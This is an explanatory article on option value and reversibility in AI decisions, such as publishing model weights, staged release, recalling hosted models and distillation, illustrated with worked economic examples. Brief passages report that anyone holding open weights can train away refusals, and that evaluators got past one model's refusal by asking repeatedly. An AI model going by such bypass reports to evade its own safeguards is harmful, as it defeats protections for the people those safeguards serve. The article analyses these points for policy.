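# Option value and reversibility as criteria for AI strategy choices

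## What are option value and reversibility?

People who advise on artificial intelligence (AI) use option value and reversibility to compare courses of action. For example, a company that has finished training an AI model may have to choose between publishing the model's weights now and publishing them in six months. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. If the company publishes now, outsiders will download copies that it can't take back. If it waits, it can still publish in six months or decide not to publish at all.

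OpenAI faced this choice in July 2025. Days before the planned release of a model with public weights, its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed it for more safety tests and pointed out that nobody can pull weights back once they are out, as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes the weights of its own models, makes the general case for waiting, which is that release is irreversible, whereas a private model may become less risky to release as defences improve, and its developer can release it then.

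An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and run. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access online, so they can still change or withdraw the service. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and most are now closed. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and much of the argument about irreversible choices concerns whether and when to build it.

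Companies make many of these choices when they decide what to train and release. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for safety work, and that OpenAI has paused internal training runs to meet its safety standards. Governments decide what to permit, fund or build themselves. One of their tools is export controls, which Khawam (2026) discusses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, urges governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI later, which Barnett thinks would require only a small sacrifice today. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises the leaders of any US government project to build AGI (artificial general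 intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas) to keep the option of abandoning the race if compelling evidence shows that they cannot run it safely. Funders choose which research and organisations to support, and campaigners choose what to demand and whom to ally with.

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions govern AI, uses "retained option value" to mean an institution's practical ability to change course after it has committed resources. An option is worth little if nobody in the institution has the power to use it. For example, an advisory panel adds nothing to the institution's ability to change course if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment.

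### The two definitions

The economic idea began with goods that people value without using. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that society may do well to subsidise certain goods that private firms cannot supply at a profit. The standard example is Sequoia National Park in California. A person unsure of ever visiting can have a selfish reason to support a tax for the park's upkeep, because she might one day want to go. Entry fees do not capture this value, because people who have not visited do not pay them.

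Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, took the idea over for the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. They define the option value of a possible choice as the expected value of having that choice available, where expected value means the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. (Economists also speak of quasi-option value, the value of what one will learn by delaying an irreversible decision, given that one delays; it belongs to the formal models of waiting.)

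Their definition of reversibility is more unusual. The reversibility of a decision to move from state A to state B is the inverse of the direct cost of returning to A, so a higher cost means lower reversibility. If a builder has developed part of Sequoia, the direct cost of return includes demolishing the buildings, replanting the trees and importing the animals. It excludes the tax revenue lost when businesses have to leave, because that is a cost of being a park again rather than of becoming one. If return is impossible, the direct cost is infinite and reversibility is zero.

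On this measure the company's two options look very different, because it can publish private weights with some preparation and an upload, but to make them private again it would have to find and delete every copy in the world. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore still take most of the opportunities that publication would bring, while a company that has published has lost whatever depended on secrecy. Schubert and Garfinkel were writing about the effective altruism movement, which could ally itself with a political party, grow large, or relax its norms of honesty. Each of these steps looked easier to take than to undo.

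They also explain why live decisions are so often lopsided in this way. Once somebody takes the course that is hard to leave, the question stops coming up, so the remaining debates are mostly about whether to move from a status quo that is easy to leave to a new state that is hard to leave.

### Weighing a hard-to-reverse decision

Schubert and Garfinkel list reversibility as one of five fundamental considerations, and low reversibility does not settle a decision by itself. The first consideration is core expected value, the value one expects from a strategy if one never switches out of it. A large enough advantage in core expected value outweighs the other considerations. If a company had good grounds to think that publishing would do far more good than harm, it should publish, whether or not it could reverse that step. How much reversibility counts for or against a step depends on how much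 one could gain from being able to go back. The direct cost of the step also counts. For a movement that wants to grow, this is the time and money it spends on outreach and the members it drives away by growing.

The other two considerations are uncertainty about core expected value and uncertainty about reversibility and direct cost. The first makes it useful to be able to reverse a choice. As an example of the second, nobody can say with much confidence how hard it would be to restore a norm of integrity after dropping it. Schubert and Garfinkel think this may be a reason to wait for a firmer estimate, from research or a small trial, before taking a path that one only suspects is irreversible.

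Reversibility is therefore worthless in two opposite situations. In the first, the company knows for certain what publication will bring, so it publishes if the result is good, refuses if the result is bad, and never wants to reverse its choice. In the second, the company has no idea what publication will bring, and no test, experience with other models or amount of time will change that. In six months it will face the same choice with the same evidence, so it will have no more reason to change its mind than it has today.

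Reversibility is valuable between these extremes, when people are unsure now but expect to be less unsure later. Schubert and Garfinkel take this to be the most common case. Some of the learning comes before the decision, through research and testing, which is a reason to delay. Some comes only after the decision, from watching how the strategy performs, and people can act on it only if they can still reverse the decision. A company that publishes weights will learn much from what people do with them, but it can apply the lesson only to its next model. Staged release is meant to provide some of this second kind of learning early. Thinking Machines suggests opening a model first through monitored online access, hosted customisation and access for vetted defenders, and widening access only as the evidence supports it.

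A reader who commented on the forum copy of Garfinkel and Schubert's article worried that being able to reverse a strategy also makes it possible to abandon one that is working well. This is mainly a problem if the people who hold the option later will judge worse than those deciding now, for instance because they are more frightened, more hurried or less honest.

### Three qualifications

In conversation, people usually argue for preserving option value by saying that an action is irreversible and we can still take it later, so we should wait, even if acting now would be right if this were our only chance. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, accepts that this argument often captures something important but finds it too simple in three ways.

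Irreversibility is a matter of degree. No one can change the fact that an action happened, so what matters is how far its effects would persist if we came to regret them. We may work to undo the effects, or they may wash out without our help, either because things drift back to where they were or because the same change would have happened anyway. MichaelA gives the example of a campaign to make politicians care about an issue. If the campaign turns out to have been a mistake, the campaigners can stop, and other priorities will gradually push the issue off the agenda. MichaelA expects washing out to matter more than active reversal in most cases, having found few examples of active reversal that looked both effective and decent.

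For AI strategy, reversibility is more usefully defined as how easily and completely people can undo the effects of a decision than as how easily they can reverse the decision itself. By the narrower definition, releasing a model's weights is practically irreversible because nobody can recall them. But if another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later, the release makes less difference to the world after those six months, although the effects of what attackers did with the model in the meantime remain.

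DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, uses a comparison of this kind in its release policy. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company places each new model in one of three tiers, with separate ratings for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It can publish the weights of a model that falls below the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds that one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model is at the global frontier, DeepSeek will not publish its weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the company's red lines. DeepSeek assesses downloadable models separately from its online services and tests them without the safeguards that those services add. As Liu notes, those safeguards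 do not come with the weights.

The lowest tier assumes that one more model about as capable as existing ones changes little. Thinking Machines also compared its own model, Inkling, with existing models, and judged that comparison important but not sufficient. The company also considered whether making the model accessible or easy to customise would make harmful abilities easier to use.

MichaelA's next qualification is that even when "we can still do it later", delay often reduces the benefits. If work on a problem is useful only before a certain date, each year's delay in recruiting people loses a year of their work. Delay can also mean missing the limited period in which an action is possible. While the company with the unpublished model waits six months, researchers and businesses go without it. If open-weight models do trail the frontier by only four to seven months, rivals may have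 published something as good by then. The short gap therefore makes the effects of release less lasting than they look, but it also increases what is lost by waiting.

Finally, delaying can be better than acting now only if one expects to have better information later or expects the action to become more beneficial. MichaelA thinks that better information usually arrives, though how much varies a lot from case to case, and that actions more often lose value with time than gain it. The second condition adds to Schubert and Garfinkel's account. Waiting may be better even if the company learns nothing new about its model, because software makers use the six months to fix flaws that the model could exploit. But if the company can foresee that improvement, it has a reason to schedule the release for later, which is different from a reason to keep its options open.

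### Is the rule a tautology?

In the comments on the forum copy of the 2017 article, one person called its title "pretty tautological", and another thought the article spent a lot of effort on claims that nobody really disputes. Someone replied that such writing helps bring newcomers up to date and lays foundations for later work. Another commenter thought the warning against politicisation was controversial, because well-known effective altruists had just backed Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and the campaign against Brexit.

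The critics are right about the title. If option value is the value of having a choice, a decision that removes the choice removes that value by definition. But such a decision can still be correct, so the title alone doesn't show which decision to make. The advice rests on other claims, which, unlike the title, could be false.

*Metis AI* (2026), summarising 1974 work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, explains that a standard comparison of expected values treats a decision as a single event and gives too little weight to the ability to act differently once new information arrives. People who reason this way commit too early. For example, an adviser who compares only "publish now" with "never publish" leaves out the option to "publish in six months if the tests go well".

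People also tend to know less about strategies that are hard to reverse. They know most about strategies they have already tried, and they have rarely tried the hard-to-reverse ones, because trying one would have committed them to it. Schubert and Garfinkel allow for exceptions where someone else's experience is a good guide, as it is with careers. Releasing model weights is partly such an exception. A company can learn from other companies' releases, but only up to the level of capability that they have released.

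If a movement repeatedly has the chance to take a step that is hard to reverse, and the probability that it does so never falls below some small floor, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. At 5 per cent a year, it is more likely than not to do so within fourteen years. This happens faster when many parties can each act alone, because the larger the group, the more likely it is that one member goes ahead, whether or not that is wise. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers of frontier models are in roughly this position with open weights, because each new model reopens the question of whether to release and a single release settles it for everyone. A law or a strong shared norm could remove the floor by pushing the yearly probability towards zero. Without one, a series of separate decisions to wait will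 probably end in release, even if nobody ever concludes that release is the better policy.

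## How is the value of waiting calculated?

Suppose the company with the unpublished model expects publication to turn out well with probability 0.6, for a benefit of 100, and badly with probability 0.4, for a loss of 120. The numbers are illustrative, and the units could be dollars or anything else that can be added up. Publishing now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12, and never publishing is worth 0. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares only these two options and recommends publishing, because the net present value (expected benefits minus expected costs, with later ones discounted to today's terms) is positive.

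If the company waits one period, the benefit and the loss each shrink by a tenth, to 90 and 108, but the company learns which one it faces. It will publish if the news is good and keep the weights private if the news is bad. The bad case then contributes nothing, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54, which is the option value of the choice.

Environmental economists and financial economists worked out this kind of calculation separately, and they measure the value of waiting in slightly different ways.

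### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, took up the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated uncertain effects as certain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now, which is irreversible, or preserve it and decide again in a second period. The planner doesn't yet know the later benefits of either choice, but will learn them at the start of the second period.

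A planner who expects to learn finds the better course for each thing she might learn, then averages the values of those choices. A planner who ignores learning first averages each course's value across the possibilities, then picks the course with the higher average. Preserving the land for now is worth at least as much to the planner who expects to learn, and the difference between the two valuations is the quasi-option value. Fisher concedes that choosing by averages may seem irrational, but adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have done it.

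If the company waits and learns nothing, it will publish next period on the same evidence, for an expected value of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If it learns the truth, waiting is worth 54. The quasi-option value is therefore 54 − 10.8 = 43.2. Multiplying the delayed loss of 108 by its probability of 0.4 gives the same number, because learning only changes what the company does in the bad case, where it no longer publishes.

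Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible course too often, even if they are risk-neutral. So the company does not need to be risk-averse to prefer waiting, since 54 and 12 are both expected values, not adjusted for risk. Fisher contrasts this with an older concept of option value, close to Weisbrod's argument about Sequoia, that depends on risk aversion and can be negative.

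### Real options

The other tradition is best known from *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a book by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. In finance, a call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory has a similar right, which economists call a real option, and building the factory uses it up. Pindyck had already pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that most investment spending is largely irreversible and can be delayed.

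In the book's best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has a net present value of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the net present value is $773. The firm gains $173 by waiting, even though it loses a year's sales. Dixit and Pindyck conclude that a firm should count the value of the option it gives up as part of the cost of investing.

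Their measure is the best result available to someone who can act now or later, minus the best result available to someone who must act now or never. For the company that is 54 − 12 = 42. Fisher argued that this measure and quasi-option value are equivalent, but his derivation works only if someone who could not learn would also prefer to postpone. If the company could not learn, it would publish now, because publishing now is worth 12 and publishing later on the same evidence is worth 10.8. Mensink and Requate corrected the error in 2005, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out the general relation. It includes one more quantity, which Traeger calls the simple option value. This is the value of being able to act later if one learns nothing in the meantime.

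| Quantity | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value | Acting now with never acting | 12 − 0 = 12 |
| Simple option value | Waiting without learning with never acting | 10.8 − 0 = 10.8 |
| Quasi-option value | Waiting and learning with waiting without learning | 54 − 10.8 = 43.2 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | Waiting and learning with acting now | 54 − 12 = 42 |

If acting now is worth more than never acting, and waiting is worth more than either, the Dixit-Pindyck value equals the quasi-option value plus the simple option value minus the net present value. Here that is 43.2 + 10.8 − 12 = 42.

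The gap between 43.2 and 42 is small, but the two numbers measure different things. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value means that one should wait, while a positive quasi-option value means only that someone who waited would benefit from learning. If delay reduced the value by 85 per cent instead of 10, the quasi-option value would still be positive, at 7.2, but waiting would be worth only 9 in all, and the company should publish now for 12. So to judge a claim that a delay has "option value", one needs to know what was subtracted.

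### Why bad news matters and good news does not

Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) explains swings in investment over the business cycle by changes in what firms gain from waiting for information. In the 1980 working-paper version, he says a firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that new information will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

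For the company, delay reduces the benefit by 10 in the good case, or 6 on average. Publishing now would lose 120 with probability 0.4, or 48 on average. The difference is 42, as before. The size of the good outcome affects this difference only if it changes how much is lost by delay. If the benefit were 1,000 instead of 100, and delay still reduced it by 10, publishing now would be worth 552 and waiting 594, so the gain from waiting would still be 42. The economist Yishay Maoz calls this result Bernanke's "Bad News Principle".

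Bernanke's rule is easy to overstate. It treats the loss from delay as a separate, known amount, but in practice delay usually loses more when the benefit is larger. If delay always loses a tenth of the benefit, then with a benefit of 1,000 waiting is worth 540 and publishing now is worth 552, so the company should publish. Publishing now is the better choice whenever the benefit is above 800. People who expect very large benefits from a technology can therefore accept Bernanke's rule and still object to waiting.

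The principle also applies only to the decision whether to go ahead now. If the possible loss were 200, publishing now would be worth −20, and the company would hold back anyway. Learning would still be valuable, but only because the news might be good.

Bernanke also concludes that a project with a small positive net present value may be worth starting today, while one with an arbitrarily large net present value should be delayed, because the decision depends on how much the investor could soon regret investing. Uncertainty that nobody expects to shrink soon does not affect the decision, much as Schubert and Garfinkel found for reversibility. He illustrates both points with a country that imports energy after exporters have formed a cartel. Investors can build energy-intensive or energy-saving machines. Either kind is sure to earn something, and idle money earns nothing, but investors may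 build neither for a time because they do not know whether the cartel will last. Once its survival seems likely enough, they invest all their accumulated funds at once in energy-saving machines.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Waiting is worth 54 only if the company can certainly still publish next period. If the opportunity may disappear, the value of waiting is 54 multiplied by the chance that the opportunity survives. Waiting is then better than acting now only if that chance exceeds 12/54, or about 22 per cent.

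The example has also assumed that the company is certain to learn the truth if it waits. Suppose instead that there is only a 20 per cent chance of learning it, and that otherwise the company publishes next period without knowing. Waiting is now worth 0.2 × 54 + 0.8 × 10.8 = 19.44. If the opportunity is sure to last, this is still better than the 12 from publishing now. Even a 3 per cent chance of learning the truth would be enough, because delay only reduces the value of publishing without knowing from 12 to 10.8. But if the opportunity may disappear, its chance of survival must now exceed 12/19.44, or about 62 per cent, for waiting to be better. A low chance of learning and a risk of losing the opportunity weaken the case for waiting much more together than either does alone.

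Finally, suppose the act is partly reversible, as it is when a company offers a model only as an online service. Suppose also that the company can stop a bad outcome after it has caused a loss of 12, and that stopping it adds a further loss of c. Acting now is then worth 60 − 0.4 × (12 + c), which exceeds the 54 from waiting only if c is less than 3. But even if c is 20, acting now is worth 47.2 rather than 12, which closes most of the gap with waiting.

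### What the calculation takes for granted

The company in this example knew its probabilities, but a rough estimate would have been enough, because acting now beats waiting only if the good outcome has a probability above 92 per cent. In other cases the answer may depend on a probability that nobody knows. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on environmental cost-benefit analysis, discusses climate change as such a case, with the added difficulty that warming is hard to reverse and money spent on preventing it is hard to recover. If waiting will reveal something about the probabilities themselves, the same reasoning applies, though one can no longer quantify the result.

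Bernanke's model has a single investor, and the example so far has also left out the company's rivals. Suppose that five rivals each have a 20 per cent chance of publishing an equivalent model during the wait, with the same effects on the world. The chance that none of them publishes is about a third, so the gain to the world from this company's waiting falls from 42 to about 14. If the company cares about its own profits and the first to publish takes the market, it loses its opportunity when a rival publishes, and the 22 per cent threshold applies.

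The calculation also assumes that whoever holds the option next period will use it well. Suppose the company's later managers misread the news, good or bad, with probability e. Waiting is then worth 54 − 97.2e, which falls below 12 when they are wrong more than 43 per cent of the time. That is nearly as bad as tossing a coin, so ordinary incompetence does not overturn the result here. A lower error rate would overturn it if the cost of delay were higher or the possible loss smaller.

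Some of the theory holds only for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about quasi-option value must be revised when a planner can develop any fraction of a piece of land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the tendency to hold back from irreversible investment applies more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade well-being in one period for well-being in another.

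There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger value when they asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The compensation people implicitly wanted for committing now, when they could have waited a year and learned more, was over 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the improvement. In the running example, the quasi-option value is 80 per cent of the value of waiting, but only because the example has a large possible loss, little loss from delay and perfect learning.

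### When a series of steps is not an option

Splitting one large payment into several small ones adds flexibility only if the organisation can stop paying, and does stop when the results are bad. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, warn that a sequence of investments is not in itself a real option. Many organisations nevertheless say they are keeping their options open because they proceed in stages.

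In the running example, suppose that the company opens its model in stages, collects the evidence, and then publishes the weights whatever the evidence shows. The bad case must then be counted again, so the expected value falls from 54 to 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 108 = 10.8, which is less than the company would have got by publishing on the first day. The quasi-option value came entirely from the company's willingness to stop if the evidence was bad.

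Adner and Levinthal give several reasons why organisations fail to stop projects. The owner of a share option can watch the share price but cannot influence it, and the option expires on a fixed date. A firm developing a new technology influences the outcome and usually has no such deadline. Missing a technical target does not prove that the firm would have missed it with more time or money, or that the product would fail in another market. Since nobody can prove failure, the firm can always make a respectable case for continuing.

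Senior executives and project managers also have different interests. An executive with many projects sees each one as an option she holds. The managers of a single project may have careers that depend on it, and Adner and Levinthal describe them as "being the option". One technology firm they spoke to kept a "death row" of projects that it had formally recognised should end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

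Their remedy is to fix the goals, the deadlines and the permitted changes of direction before the first payment, so that stopping later needs no fresh argument. This rigidity can sacrifice discoveries, because projects that fail at their original purpose often turn up something else worth pursuing. Commentators on the article treated the difficulty as one of implementation. Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that this view ignores the trade-off, since an organisation that is good at abandoning projects will also abandon some discoveries. They think real options suit well-specified investments, such as a foreign factory or a licence, better than open-ended development of new products. By that standard, a company that says it is releasing a model in stages has an option only to the extent that it has said what would make it stop.

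### Paying to learn

In the calculations above, information arrives by itself while the company waits. Bernanke noted that it may not, and that learning by doing could give investors a reason to go ahead under uncertainty. A small trial is often the cheapest way to learn by doing. Suppose that waiting has only a 20 per cent chance of revealing the truth, so that it is worth 19.44, whereas a trial during the same period would reveal it for certain. With the trial, the later decision is worth 54, so the company should be willing to pay up to 34.56 for the trial, minus the value of any harm it does.

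*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system fully now, run a small pilot, or wait. Full deployment earns money at once, but the firm can't recover what it spends on installation, and the installed system may capture only part of later progress in AI. In the next period, the firm sees how far AI has advanced. If it piloted or waited, it then deploys only if that is profitable. The pilot earns nothing directly, but it makes the firm better at using AI, for instance by teaching it how to prepare its data and check the system's output.

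A pilot is therefore better than waiting exactly when it is expected to increase the value of the later decision by more than the pilot costs. In one illustrative case, an early installation would capture a fifth of later progress. On a scale where the pilot costs 0.12, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014 and full deployment is worth −0.098. If the installation would capture four fifths of later progress instead, full deployment is the best option, worth 0.358. If AI is also expected to improve more slowly, the pilot is worth −0.103, which is worse than doing nothing.

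These figures show that a pilot can be the best choice, but not how often it is. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI and may hold investments affected by the subject. The model has only two periods, leaves out strategic competition, and treats what the firm will learn from the pilot as known beforehand. It also concerns a firm's skill in using AI, and assumes that news about the technology arrives at the same time whether or not the firm runs a pilot. The result therefore does not apply directly to trials meant to find out whether a system is dangerous.

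Tewari also asks what observable condition would turn a pilot into full deployment and what condition would end the pilot. A firm without an answer can keep paying for pilots indefinitely, and it has the problem Adner and Levinthal described, in which nobody has grounds to stop a project.

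## Which decisions about building and releasing AI are hard to undo?

In the worked example, a company that could stop a bad outcome at a cost of 20 did almost as well by acting immediately as by waiting. A real developer's cost of stopping depends mainly on what other people have by then, such as a copy of the weights or a business that relies on the product.

### Publishing a model's weights

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, repair safeguards as people find weaknesses, choose who gets access and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses all of these options when it publishes the weights. The published model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often train it to stop refusing. When DeepSeek's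 V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration described the same mechanism two years earlier in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024): a hosting site can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. Mistral AI, a French developer, released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to avoid control by any one party.

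NTIA nevertheless found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised leaving open weights unrestricted for now, monitoring the risks and preserving the option to restrict some classes of model later. That option covers only models not yet published. NTIA also recognized that enough evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after somebody had built or released a dangerous model.

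On 14 August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks and give access only to selected security partners in the meantime (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai reports that this ability grew faster than it expected (*GLM-5.3*). It then published the weights, having acknowledged that it would no longer control how people modified or used them. In late October, the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*). If this finding had come during the two-week delay, Z.ai could have responded by keeping the weights private, but by October only defenders could respond,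 for instance by delivering fixes faster.

Governments can still limit some effects of a release. NTIA noted that people are more likely to run large models in commercial data centres, which makes legal takedown requests more likely to work. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, far too many for an ordinary computer. But takedown requests become less effective as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

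How soon the effects of a release fade depends on when the next comparable open model would have appeared. Researchers usually measure something related, the gap between open models and the closed frontier, by counting the months between the release of a new open model and that of the earlier closed model it matches. AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

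Other tests give different estimates of how far open models lag. Epoch AI puts the gap in general capability at four months on average since January 2026, up from about three in October 2025, and the gap in cyber capability at six to seven months in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, but on AISI's short cyber tasks the same model was five months behind. The choice of test may explain part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of eight to ten months where the test data are private, but only four to six where they are public and developers could have trained on them.

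A single impressive model is also weak evidence that the gap has closed. When the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the best closed models, at least on cyber capability.

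For a developer deciding whether to publish a model, the time until the next comparable open model matters more than how far open models lag behind the closed frontier, and it is shorter. Between April and August 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot announced GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If either company had kept one of these private, the public would probably have had something comparable within a few months. Each company can therefore fairly say that its own release changed little, but together the releases have permanently given the public capabilities only months behind the frontier.

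### Withdrawing a hosted model

Switching off a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people is far easier to reverse than uploading a file, though it looks more drastic. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the model because it had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone that day because it had no reliable way to check nationality.

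Access returned on 1 July, after what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a fragile truce. The model came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests than before. Anthropic thought the recall unjustified and warned that applying the same standard elsewhere would halt almost all new releases. But even if the recall was a mistake, its direct effect was that customers went without the model for 19 days.

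Staged access is even easier to adjust. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners working on defensive security. It could add or remove partners at any time, as Z.ai could during its two weeks of restricted access.

Recalling a model doesn't necessarily make its capabilities unavailable, because other models may have them too. The report that alarmed the government included one working exploit, and Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same one, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, since it supported the case for restoring Fable 5.

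### What rivals learn from outputs and papers

Even hosted access is not fully reversible, because customers keep the model's answers and a rival can train its own model on them. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Closing accounts did little because the services that resold access replaced them, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

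In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese companies, called distillation the core of those companies' AI development, and alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for only about 18 days (three in June and fifteen in July) when K3 appeared on 16 July. If the agencies are right, a few weeks of hosted access gave a rival training data that it could keep even if access were later withdrawn.

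The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Epoch AI dates to August and September 2025. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, but argued that the practice is widespread in both countries (translated by Georgetown University's CSET in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

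How much a developer gives away by offering access to a model depends on how much distillation contributes to a rival's model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), from Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other models, argues that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that the large gains come from the reinforcement learning. If so, distillation gives rivals a head start, but they still have to do the hardest part themselves. Anthropic's evidence makes this distinction somewhat less clear, because DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and such grades can be used directly in reinforcement learning.

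The agencies recommend remedies such as detecting suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers those accounts receive. These measures reduce what rivals collect from then on, but the developer can't remove what a rival's model has already learned.

A published method spreads more freely than a model's answers because people can read about it without an account. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models based on the transformer design, scaling laws (which relate a model's performance to the resources used in training) and reasoning models. It discusses replicating such innovations as a way for developers with less computing power to keep up. A developer can delay publishing a paper, but it can't take the method back once others understand it. Readers still need skill and computing power to turn a paper into a model, so publishing a method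 usually takes effect more slowly than publishing weights.

### When users depend on a model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had become attached to the model. Others needed more time to move their work to a new one, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it announced a second retirement. By then, OpenAI had changed the personality of later models in response to the complaints, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

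OpenAI could remove or restore GPT-4o whenever it liked, and the difficulty was entirely on the users' side. Its second attempt to remove the model came about six months after the first, following changes to two later models. Even then, the 0.1 per cent of users choosing GPT-4o amounted to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If that figure counts people on free plans, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share was higher among users who had the option.

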